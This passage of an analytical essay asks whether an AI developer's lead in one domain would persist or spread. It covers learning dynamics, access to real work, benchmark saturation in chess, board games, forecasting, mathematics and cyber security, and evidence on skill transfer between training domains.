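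Hanson drew two more reasons from the history of AI. First, older researchers had told his generation that most new designs rearrange old ones. This is hearsay, though it comes from people who had seen many designs. Second, he observed that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that recent successes owed a lot to combining many small contributions. His example was IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!.

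The remaining reason is the most relevant to specialists. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that could rewrite some of its own rules for making discoveries. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. He then built Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. In 2011 Cyc knew a lot but still didn't learn fast. Hanson suggested that it might need more knowledge, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format, but almost any failure could be excused that way. Yudkowsky thought instead that Eurisko's first changes to its rules helped it make a few more, and that it then stalled because it was so much weaker than the human intelligence that had produced it.

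If Lenat was right, learning has increasing returns, but which agents benefit depends on whether knowledge of one field helps them learn another. Suppose an agent's learning speed in a field equals the amount of useful knowledge it has. A has 10 units of law and 1 of medicine, and B has the reverse. If only knowledge of the same field is useful, A learns law ten times as fast as B, and B learns medicine ten times as fast as A. If all knowledge is equally useful, both learn both subjects at a speed of 11, and an agent with 20 units of each would learn either at a speed of 40. The first case produces specialists, while in the second the agent that knows most in total pulls ahead in every field. Lenat's lesson could therefore equally support the view that one learner dominates.

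Hanson argued mainly against the idea that a small team would suddenly take over the world, and his arguments are compatible with one large company accumulating the most knowledge. In 2008 he also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when designs depend on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, and competitors may all survive if each can adapt to a different niche. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They disagreed about which factors would be strongest for AI.

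### Access to real problems

A developer with enough money to buy computers may still be unable to buy practice at winning lawsuits. Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at whatever they can practise, and that for most jobs the only source of practice is the job itself. He is arguing against the idea that AI systems doing AI research inside a datacentre would quickly become superhuman at everything else.

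The internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them step by step. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For other jobs, Reed compares current training to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers. An engineer there may spend a week on a task that fixes one observed failure. If developers have to add skills one at a time, a lead in one field helps little in the next. Reed admits that he may be underestimating how widely this kind of training generalises.

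Reed argues that better algorithms, even if they need less data, won't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He doesn't think developers can simulate it either, because they need real results to check the simulation. He reports that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. And some information, such as which product customers prefer, doesn't exist until customers choose.

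Reed is less convincing about an AI that learns as well as a person. He doubts that automated researchers could perfect such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on, but it doesn't need to be perfect. People start new jobs without any record of how their predecessors worked and learn as they go. Sutskever similarly imagines his superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little at first and goes out to learn programming or medicine. A learner like that doesn't need a dataset in advance, but it still needs a hospital to give it access before it can learn medicine there.

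The people who control access to problems could therefore decide who holds a field. If a hospital group deals only with A, B can't match A in that group's work at any price, but if it admits both, both can learn. Reed thinks organisations with data on real work have far more power than they realise, and he suggests that Europe could draw such power from its long record of science and industry. He also thinks an AI company's best strategy may be to use its own AI to run whole businesses in one industry after another.

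That strategy could end where Patel expects, with one company in every field, but it would take longer. In the earlier example, a company that could enter only five fields a year would need 20 years to enter all 100, however much money it had. Rivals with their own learners would have most of that time to occupy the other fields. This limit on the rate of entry, which the entry example lacked, seems to be the best support for Sutskever's intuition. How strong that support is depends on how fast real organisations let AI agents in and whether they insist on using several suppliers.

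Access matters much less where agents can practise on their own. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, surpassed centuries of human experience in days by playing against itself. In a field like Go, any developer with enough computers can train an agent this way, so an incumbent's years of experience protect it very little. The essay *Limits to Learning* treats this as a special case, since self-play gives a Go program almost unlimited data and few real activities have a perfect simulator. Sutskever told Patel that self-play, at least as researchers have used it, develops only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. Litigation needs all of these, so an incumbent there may be easier to match than one in surgery, though a rival would still have to learn how real judges decide.

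### What one learner can learn alone

*Limits to Learning* also argues that no individual, however intelligent, can learn much more than is known in the culture around it. Like Hanson, it credits culture for humans' lead over other primates. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they lacked what the Inuit knew about igloos, local animals and clothing. The essay makes the same point about AI by asking whether the reader would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers.

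A newcomer to a field therefore learns quickly at first, by copying what others have worked out, and then slowly, by trial and error like everyone else. *Limits to Learning* argues that child prodigies seldom contribute much to science as adults because they reach the limit of what they can copy at 15 instead of 25, and after that they are not much faster than their peers. An incumbent is protected from newcomers only by what it discovered in the slow stage and kept to itself.

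A commenter objected that some people are much better than others at copying ideas and putting them to new uses, and that intelligence affects how fast one learns. The reply was that even John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, made fairly incremental contributions, and that getting more data soon matters more than extracting more from the data one has. But this compares humans only with each other. The essay says humans outdid chimpanzees because evolution made humans far better at imitation. An AI system that was better at imitation than humans by a similar margin might get through the fast stage of learning in every field before anyone else had finished it in one.

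The larger problem is that a million copies of one model are a group, so the limits on a lone learner may not apply to them. *Limits to Learning* warns that AI agents are easy to copy and that groups of them could build a culture of their own. Copies that all think alike would make a poor culture, but this may be fixable. Sutskever told Patel that agents working on the same problem have a reason to try something different if they can see each other's approaches. A developer could use competition between its own agents to produce specialists, and give each one a field. Every field would then have its own expert, as Sutskever expects, but the same company would collect the fees from all of them.

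## What measured performance says about saturation within a domain

How long a leader stays ahead in a field depends partly on whether skill in that field levels off. Many charts of AI test scores flatten near the top, but this can have several causes. A rival can catch up simply by continuing to learn only if skill itself has levelled off.

### Three causes of a flat line

Scores may stop rising because the test has no harder questions, which is called a *test ceiling*. Suppose agents A and B both find every faulty clause in a test of 100 contracts. Neither can score higher, but A may still be much better at longer or stranger contracts that weren't on the test.

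Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have a best possible result, or *task ceiling*. If A has reached it, B can catch up just by learning for longer.

With *diminishing returns*, improvement never stops, but each further gain takes more computing power, money or experience than the one before, as in the loss formula of Gundlach and colleagues. A can then stay ahead for as long as it uses more of these resources than B, but keeping the same lead takes more and more of them.

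If a test ceiling made A and B score alike, a harder test will separate them again. Recognising a task ceiling requires knowing the best possible result independently of the agents. If each gain in skill takes more computing power than the last, this shows up best on a chart of skill against computing power. A chart of skill against time can hide it, because developers have spent more every year.

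Scores on a test would start low, climb and flatten out whether AI progress was slowing down or speeding up, which is a strong objection to inferring anything about progress from the shape of the curve. Scores start low because researchers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass. They climb gradually because designers often mix easy and hard questions to keep a test useful for longer, and they flatten out because higher scores leave less room for improvement. When models pass nearly everything, researchers move to a harder test and the same pattern repeats.

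A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Let an agent's skill be x, and let its odds of answering a typical question correctly be e^x. Its skill grows faster every year:

| Year | Skill | Skill gained that year | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | | 4.7% |
| 1 | −2.8 | 0.2 | 5.7% |
| 2 | −2.2 | 0.6 | 10.0% |
| 3 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 23.1% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 55.0% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 88.1% |
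| 6 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 98.5% |

In year 6 the agent learns more than in any earlier year, but its score rises by only 10 points, compared with 33 the year before. Anyone who saw only the scores would think progress had slowed sharply.

We could recover the skill column from the scores by taking the logarithm of the odds. This works if the questions are about equally hard and the score isn't too close to 100%. At 98.5% on a test of 50 questions, an agent gets less than one question wrong on average, so a single badly worded question could greatly change the estimate of its skill.

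The objection applies to fixed lists of questions. In a game, the opponents set the difficulty, so the test gets harder as the players improve.

### Elo ratings

Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, which come from their results against each other. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%. After each game, A's rating changes by K·(S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets the size of the adjustment. With K = 20 and a 200-point lead, A gains about 5 points for a win, and loses about 5 for a draw and 15 for a defeat.

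The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as a player rated 1800 has against one rated 1600. If everybody improves by the same amount, the ratings don't change.

This may have happened to human players recently. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million tournament games played between 2015 and 2023. In September 2020, the free chess program Stockfish released a much stronger version, its first to judge positions with a neural network. Afterwards, the share of drawn games rose from about 24% to 28%, while the median rating changed little, from 1951 to 1928. Stronger players draw more often, and games between players rated 2000 were now drawn as often as games between players rated about 2144 had been before.

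Ben-Moshe and Genesove conclude that players at every level probably improved by studying with the new program, and that weaker players gained more. They couldn't observe who used it, and the pandemic interrupted tournaments at the same time. But the rise in draws also appears when they compare games between the same two people before and after, so a change in who was playing isn't the main cause.

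Ratings alone therefore can't show whether a whole field has stopped improving. Researchers also need a fixed opponent, such as an old version of a program or, ideally, a perfect player.

### Computing power and perfect play

Two older studies had a near-perfect player for comparison. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game by self-play. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and rated the models relative to it.

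In Hex on a small board, each tenfold increase in computing power for training added about 500 Elo points until agents reached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two games in three. Performance levelled off at perfect play, which is the ceiling for the task, and the best agents there were level with MoHex.

Each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Suppose B has just enough to play perfectly on an 8×8 board, and A has ten times as much. They are equal on that board, but on a 9×9 board A still plays perfectly while B falls about 420 Elo points short, which gives B an expected score of only 8% against A. Since two agents can be equal at one task and far apart at a slightly larger version of it, anyone forecasting that rivals will catch up needs to specify how hard the work is.

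In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found the same pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games, ten times as much computing power added about 220 Elo points, and the gains stayed steady until the agents were close to perfect play. The largest Connect Four agents came within ten points of a program that solves the game exactly. Neumann and Gros compared the Pentago agents with a nearly perfect player that used a database of solved positions.

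These agents' ratings climbed steadily until they had almost reached the ceiling, so an observer couldn't have told from the ratings that it was near. A leader whose skill is still growing at its usual pace may therefore be close to the point where rivals can catch up, or far from it. It's hard to tell which without a perfect player for comparison.

Whether returns to computing power fell depends on the scale used to measure strength. On the Elo scale they fell steeply, since each equal gain took ten times as much computing power as the one before. But Elo is a logarithm. On the underlying scale, doubling the computing power multiplied strength by about 1.5 in Connect Four and Pentago and by about 2.4 in Hex, so returns fell in the first two games and rose in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex was different. The cause could be the game itself, or that Jones made networks deeper as well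 as wider.

Neumann and Gros also found that larger networks reached higher ratings than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions. In these games, an agent with more computing power could therefore practice more and also learn more from the same amount of practice.

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) report that agents playing checkers and the board game Oware improved with size up to a point, then got worse. They had not reached perfect play, since agents trained on Oware with different settings achieved higher ratings. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in training. The larger networks got better at these positions and worse at the early ones that decide games.

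A fault in the training method can therefore also make a line flatten or turn down. This looks like a ceiling until somebody fixes the fault, and the first agent to fix it can move ahead again. In the same experiments, agents reduced their errors on common positions before rare ones, much as assumed in the calculation about the millionth consultant.

### Chess programs since they passed people

Nobody has solved chess, so there is no perfect player to measure against, but there is a long record of programs that are better than any human. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 could match the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, although no match tested this. They say Stockfish 18, released in 2026, is stronger than any person even on old or cheap hardware.

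Human level was clearly not a ceiling, and the programs are still improving. These are the developers' own figures for recent versions:

| Version | Elo gain over previous version | Pairs of games won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

In a pair of games, the two programs play the same opening twice and swap colours. Progress looks almost constant in the Elo column, but in the other column each version seems to dominate its predecessor less than that predecessor dominated the one before. Neither trend is certain, because the figures are the developers' best results and test conditions may have changed between versions.

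Draws make the ratings harder to interpret. According to the project's FAQ, Stockfish and programs of similar strength now draw almost every game that starts from a balanced position, especially with plenty of time. The FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would correspond to a lead of about 390.

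Stronger players draw more, so this compression gets worse as programs improve. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), a weakened Stockfish played itself 17,400 times. Draws made up 1.1% of games at the lowest strength setting and 16.2% at the highest.

Organisers respond to frequent draws by choosing openings that give one side an advantage. One person who chooses openings for two leagues at TCEC, a championship for chess programs, tries to keep draws below 80%. Organisers are again replacing tests that no longer separate competitors, even though the opponents were supposed to provide the difficulty in this domain.

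The effect can be large enough to change the conclusion. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, compares versions 14 and 17 in fast games, with 10 seconds per player plus a little for each move, and in games six times as long:

| Measure of version 17's lead | Fast games | Longer games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, from openings that favour one side | 165 | 164 |
| Elo, from ordinary three-move openings | 108 | 72 |
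| Extra thinking time version 14 needs to draw level | about 6 times | about 16 times |

When both programs have more time, the newer one's lead stays the same, shrinks by a third or nearly triples, depending on the row. In the longer games from ordinary openings, version 17 outscored version 14 in 13,475 pairs of games and was outscored in 131. The other 22,234 pairs were even, so the Elo lead was only 72 points.

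Which row matters depends on what clients would pay for. If they only wanted results from ordinary openings, version 14 would be nearly as good as version 17, and the gap would shrink as computers got faster. If they were paying for computing power, version 14 would need 16 times as much to play as well. So a rival can be almost level in results while its costs are far higher, and whether it can stay in business depends on the price of computing.

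Small leads also take many games to detect. Flick and colleagues simulated ten openings whose true win rates typically differed by about three percentage points. After 290 games with each, the opening ranked first was actually the best only about 44% of the time. The same statistics apply to agents, so near a ceiling, where true differences are small, luck mostly determines which agent ranks first after a few hundred trials.

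Extra thinking during a game also has diminishing returns. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network by self-play for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Braun then let the finished network examine different numbers of continuations before each move, and rated it against Stockfish 13 running with limited search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain |
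|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each step from 100 searches onward takes ten times as much computation and adds less playing strength than the step before. Draws could explain some of the decline, since about half of the games at the higher levels ended in one. At the two largest budgets, several searches also ran at the same time, which makes each search slightly less informed. Even so, after the last step the network has an expected score of about 69% against the same network with a tenth of the searches, so a richer player would still have had a reason to pay for the extra computation.

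Braun's result also shows how little time and data a new agent can need to enter a domain where it can practise alone. The network started with random play and no human games, and in less than three days it was competitive with a version of Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move.

The best chess programs seem close to a task ceiling when they start from balanced openings, at least if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe. They are still improving from unbalanced openings, and further gains from longer search take increasing amounts of computation.

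Computers far outperform people, but the margin depends on the task. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that computers beat us at multiplication by an astronomical factor and at chess by much less. The post argues that the best chess program could not beat the human champion if the program started without its queen. It also notes that computers mostly choose openings that people had already played for decades.

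The post suggests that machines may have a smaller advantage on more complex and open-ended tasks, and leaves open whether this will last. Part of its evidence, that AI was still poor at software engineering, is out of date. But the post usefully separates whether machines can exceed human level from how far they can exceed it, since there may be limited room above human level even if it is not a ceiling.

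### Forecasting

Forecasting has a task ceiling because some events depend on chance. A common measure of error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of an event is q and an agent forecasts p, its expected score is

q·(1 − q) + (p − q)²

An agent's expected score is the sum of the lowest error possible with the information available and the agent's own error. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 60% scores 0.22, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Most of the measured error therefore comes from chance and is shared by every forecaster.

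A very good forecaster is therefore hard to distinguish from a perfect one. Suppose a tournament has 50 independent questions, each about an event with a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster would have about a 78% chance of beating a rival who always said 60%, but only about a 57% chance of beating one who always said 67%.

In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus, a website where people and programs compete to predict events. The human entrants include experienced forecasters, so the win counts against the idea that top human performance is a ceiling. Repeated wins would be much better evidence, because the winner of a single tournament is usually lucky as well as good, and the example above suggests how much luck can matter.

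Forecasting also differs from Connect Four in that nobody knows the lowest error a forecaster could achieve. Researchers see whether an event happened but not its true probability, so they can't tell directly how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable.

Private information can also lower the floor. Suppose it divides the 70% events into two groups, where two thirds of the events have a 95% chance of happening and the rest have a 20% chance. An agent with this information could get its expected score down to 0.085, while one without it could never get below 0.21. Two agents can therefore both forecast perfectly, given what they know, and still have very different scores. If A's customers tell it things that B never hears, saturation in forecasting skill won't make their scores equal.

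### Persuasion

Expert human performance does not appear to be the ceiling for persuasion, even though people have practised it for thousands of years. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The work is a preprint, but donations are more convincing evidence than survey answers about what people believe.

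It's much less clear how far away the ceiling is. There must be one, because nobody can persuade more than 100% of an audience, but we can't tell how close it is just from knowing that an AI persuaded three times as many people as canvassers did. If canvassers persuaded 5% of people and the AI persuaded 15%, there could be a lot of room left, but at 30% and 90% there would be almost none.

A comparison with human experts measures only one generation of models, so it can't show whether newer models are still getting more persuasive. To find that out, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same audience, topics and amount of conversation, and see whether the difference between generations was shrinking. Until then, the evidence on persuasion doesn't support a claim about any of the three causes.

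If the curve turned out to be flat, researchers would need to check the measure before concluding that persuasion had saturated. For instance, an experiment that caps each person's donation also limits how high an agent can score. A charity that hires a persuasive agent for a year might care more about whether donors give again than about how much they give once.

### Mathematics

The clearest case of models reaching a test's ceiling is in mathematics. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely difficult problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

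The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI (2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Those errors may have caused some of the early models' failures, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems.

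A chart of these scores would now be flat, so nobody could use the test to tell whether the next model was better. But FrontierMath also has a set of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, most of which were still unsolved in September 2026. An agent that could solve them would be well ahead in mathematics of one that couldn't, even if both scored 100% on Tier 4.

A saturated test can also hide a gap between rivals. Suppose A scores 98% on a test and B reaches the same score six months later. B now matches A's earlier performance on those problems, but if A spent the six months getting better at problems outside the test, the overall gap may not have closed at all.

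We can't tell from the scores whether further gains take increasing amounts of computing power. We would need to know how much a model used on each problem it solved, and whether the unsolved problems are slightly harder or several orders of magnitude harder. Tier 4 also can't show directly whether human level is a ceiling, because a test with known answers can't give credit for going beyond them. Showing that would require solutions to problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

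### Cyber security

Cybersecurity researchers often measure an AI agent's skill by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. They can keep adding longer tasks, which delays the point where agents reach the test's maximum score, but tasks that take an expert weeks are expensive to build and check.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found no sign that this capability was levelling off. The length of task that models could complete had been doubling within months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

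The length of the tasks an agent can finish can keep growing even when its accuracy on individual steps is already close to 100%. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps. A chart of accuracy per step would show this improvement as only half a percentage point, but clients who need whole jobs done would see the length double.

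None of the three causes of a flat line had appeared in these results by May 2026, though the results could hide a rise in the resources needed for each gain if each new model also used much more computing power. Measuring tasks by how many hours they take people also doesn't show whether agents have surpassed the best human experts. An agent might finish a task that takes a person a day and still miss something that a top specialist would find in an hour.

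A permanent task ceiling also seems less likely here than in a board game. Defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers find and build new systems that have new weaknesses, so an agent that had learned everything about today's software would still have more to learn next year.

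## Whether skill gained in one domain carries over to others

If skill carries over between domains, the leader in one would start ahead in the next. Each domain would also be easier to enter, because training in one would provide some of the skill needed in others.

Suppose that an agent needs 100 units of training to compete in a domain, and that each unit spent on one domain is worth w units in every other. A specialist has to pay for all 100. A generalist that trains equally in n domains needs only this much in each:

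100 / (1 + (n − 1)·w)

| w | Units per domain, 10 domains | Units per domain, 100 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 |

With 100 domains and 5% transfer, a generalist needs about a sixth as much training per domain as a specialist. Its total training is still about 17 times the specialist's, so weak transfer mainly helps rich developers. If the transfer rate w is negative, because new training damages old skills, specialists need less training per domain. At w = −0.05, a generalist in ten domains needs 182 units in each.

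The formula assumes that lessons from different domains add up. If every domain teaches the same lesson, such as checking one's work, the tenth adds little to the first nine, and the generalist saves much less.

### How to find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain it. Researchers now apply similar statistics to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A made-up example has three models and three tests:

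| Model | Contracts | Tax | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Y | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Z | 80 | 50 | 60 |

Subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation puts the tests on the same scale. The scores of X, Y and Z become −1, 0 and 1 for both contracts and tax, and 0, −1 and 1 for medicine. Contracts and tax have a correlation of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with medicine.

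Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are 0.63 for contracts, 0.63 for tax and 0.46 for medicine, which give X a general score of −1.26, Y −0.46 and Z 1.72. This score accounts for 79% of the variance in the table. The other 21% remains because X scores higher than Y in medicine but lower in contracts and tax.

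The table doesn't show that Z has more of some general ability, because differences in spending could produce the same scores. Suppose that every $1 million spent on a subject adds 10 points in that subject and nothing in the others. If X's developer spent $4 million on contracts, $3 million on tax and $5 million on medicine, and the other two developers also spent in proportion to their scores, the table would be exactly the same. The general factor would then mostly measure the developers' total budgets of $12 million, $14 million and $19 million, even though no skill had transferred between subjects.

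Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the contingent world, developers work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

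### What the scores show

Across Epoch's collection of benchmarks, the first principal component captures about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and don't differ much. A test of graduate-level science has a weight of 0.30, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has 0.19. Epoch filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

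Epoch's Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale and adjusts both to fit the observed scores.

Benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so models' ranks on one benchmark typically account for about half of the variation in their ranks on another.

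Some of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Rankings are more likely to differ between benchmarks when one covers only recent models, which are the ones that compete for clients.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much stronger factor, which explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%. Krakauer also cites a 2024 analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66%. They preferred to say the scores measure "achievement" rather than intelligence, because they saw little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

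Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened once developers began training models to reason at length. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. He warns that four models are too few to confirm this. If four models' scores on four tests were unrelated, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% figure is almost no evidence about whether AI is becoming more specialised.

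After Epoch's general factor is removed, the next component gives high scores to models that are good at working as agents on a computer but worse at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic worked hard on coding agents, but that work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, so this is slight evidence for the contingent world.

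### Paying for one skill at a time

Epoch considers developers' heavy investment in specialised training data to be stronger evidence. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, simulated tasks with automatic grading. One environment might teach a model to use a web browser, another to build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that automating AI research wouldn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. He infers that developers expect their models to remain poor at generalising and at learning on the job.

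Sutskever's comparison of two students gives a reason why skill gained in one domain might not carry over to others. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and the other does well after only 100. The first has every algorithm and proof technique ready, and so has little need for whatever ability helped the second. Sutskever told Patel that companies have teams that keep adding new training environments, and he suspects that these teams take inspiration from the tests on which they want good scores. This would help explain why a model can do well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

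The comparison leaves out what the students knew beforehand. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever said that some people have "it". He pointed out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply. He treats this as a fact about how people learn and doesn't claim to know what produces it.

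The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Even if w were 0.5, a developer that wanted its model to use spreadsheets would gain as much from one hour of spreadsheet practice as from two hours of practice at anything else, so it would still buy the spreadsheet environment. Patel considers a related objection, that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy learn it at work. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company.

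A large and varied collection of environments might also teach general skills, such as how to plan, notice a mistake or explore an unfamiliar program. Epoch acknowledges that developers could be buying specialised environments even if training on them generalises very well. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) offers some support for this, as training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped AI agents more with simulated science tasks than training in a more realistic household setting did. Environments helped with unseen domains when they contained a lot of information to keep track of and required complex planning, and these features mattered more than looking similar to the new domain.

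If the general-learning account is right, a model should need less training for each new skill as it learns more skills. Developers could check this by leaving one domain out and measuring how fast a model learns it after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 others.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of transfer from the effect of budgets, because the experimenter decides what the model practises. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. Each copy trained on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, or simulation (predicting what a program does without running it).

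Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, at least on the easier tests. They improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and working with tables only when trained on problems from the same domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that practice in any kind of reasoning helped them use it.

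A comparison of fully trained 32-billion-weight models shows how little transfer there can be. SimpleRL, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 89.6% on the MATH500 test but only 1.2% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. A model trained on all six domains scored 86.0% on MATH500 and 45.2% on zebra puzzles. Its training had included zebra puzzles, so the difference in puzzle scores shows what direct training adds.

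Harder practice in one field can also reduce skill in another. The smaller model scored 21.7% on a mathematics contest after training on harder mathematics problems, compared with 15.8% after training on a mixture. But its score on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy programming, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found more transfer between some of the same domains. Reinforcement learning on tables improved simulation by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics improved it by 5.0. To explain such differences, they compared gradients. The gradient for a domain is the direction in which changing the model's weights would increase its errors there fastest, so training takes a small step, of size η, the opposite way. A step for domain i changes the error measure in domain j by about

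−η·(gᵢ · gⱼ)

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and practice in one domain reduces errors in both. If they are at right angles, it makes almost no difference to the other domain, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm. The gradients for tables matched those for simulation, science and logic fairly well. Those for mathematics and code matched the other domains weakly or negatively, perhaps because the models had already had so much of both in pretraining.

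Yang and colleagues used this to choose which domains a model should practise next, favouring those that helped the others. Compared with random choice, this raised average accuracy across 14 tests from 31.8% to 33.9% on one model and from 29.2% to 31.3% on another. A developer can therefore get more transfer by choosing training domains well, but the gain here was modest.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite about mathematics. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain the paper studied, and helped most in general reasoning. Database queries were the most isolated domain, where models trained on other domains always had a guaranteed minimum accuracy below 13%. Some of the disagreement about mathematics may arise because guaranteed minimums can differ from measured accuracies, but the choice of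 model also seems to matter.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave two models from different families the same 48,000 mathematics problems. These are some of their scores before and after, in percent:

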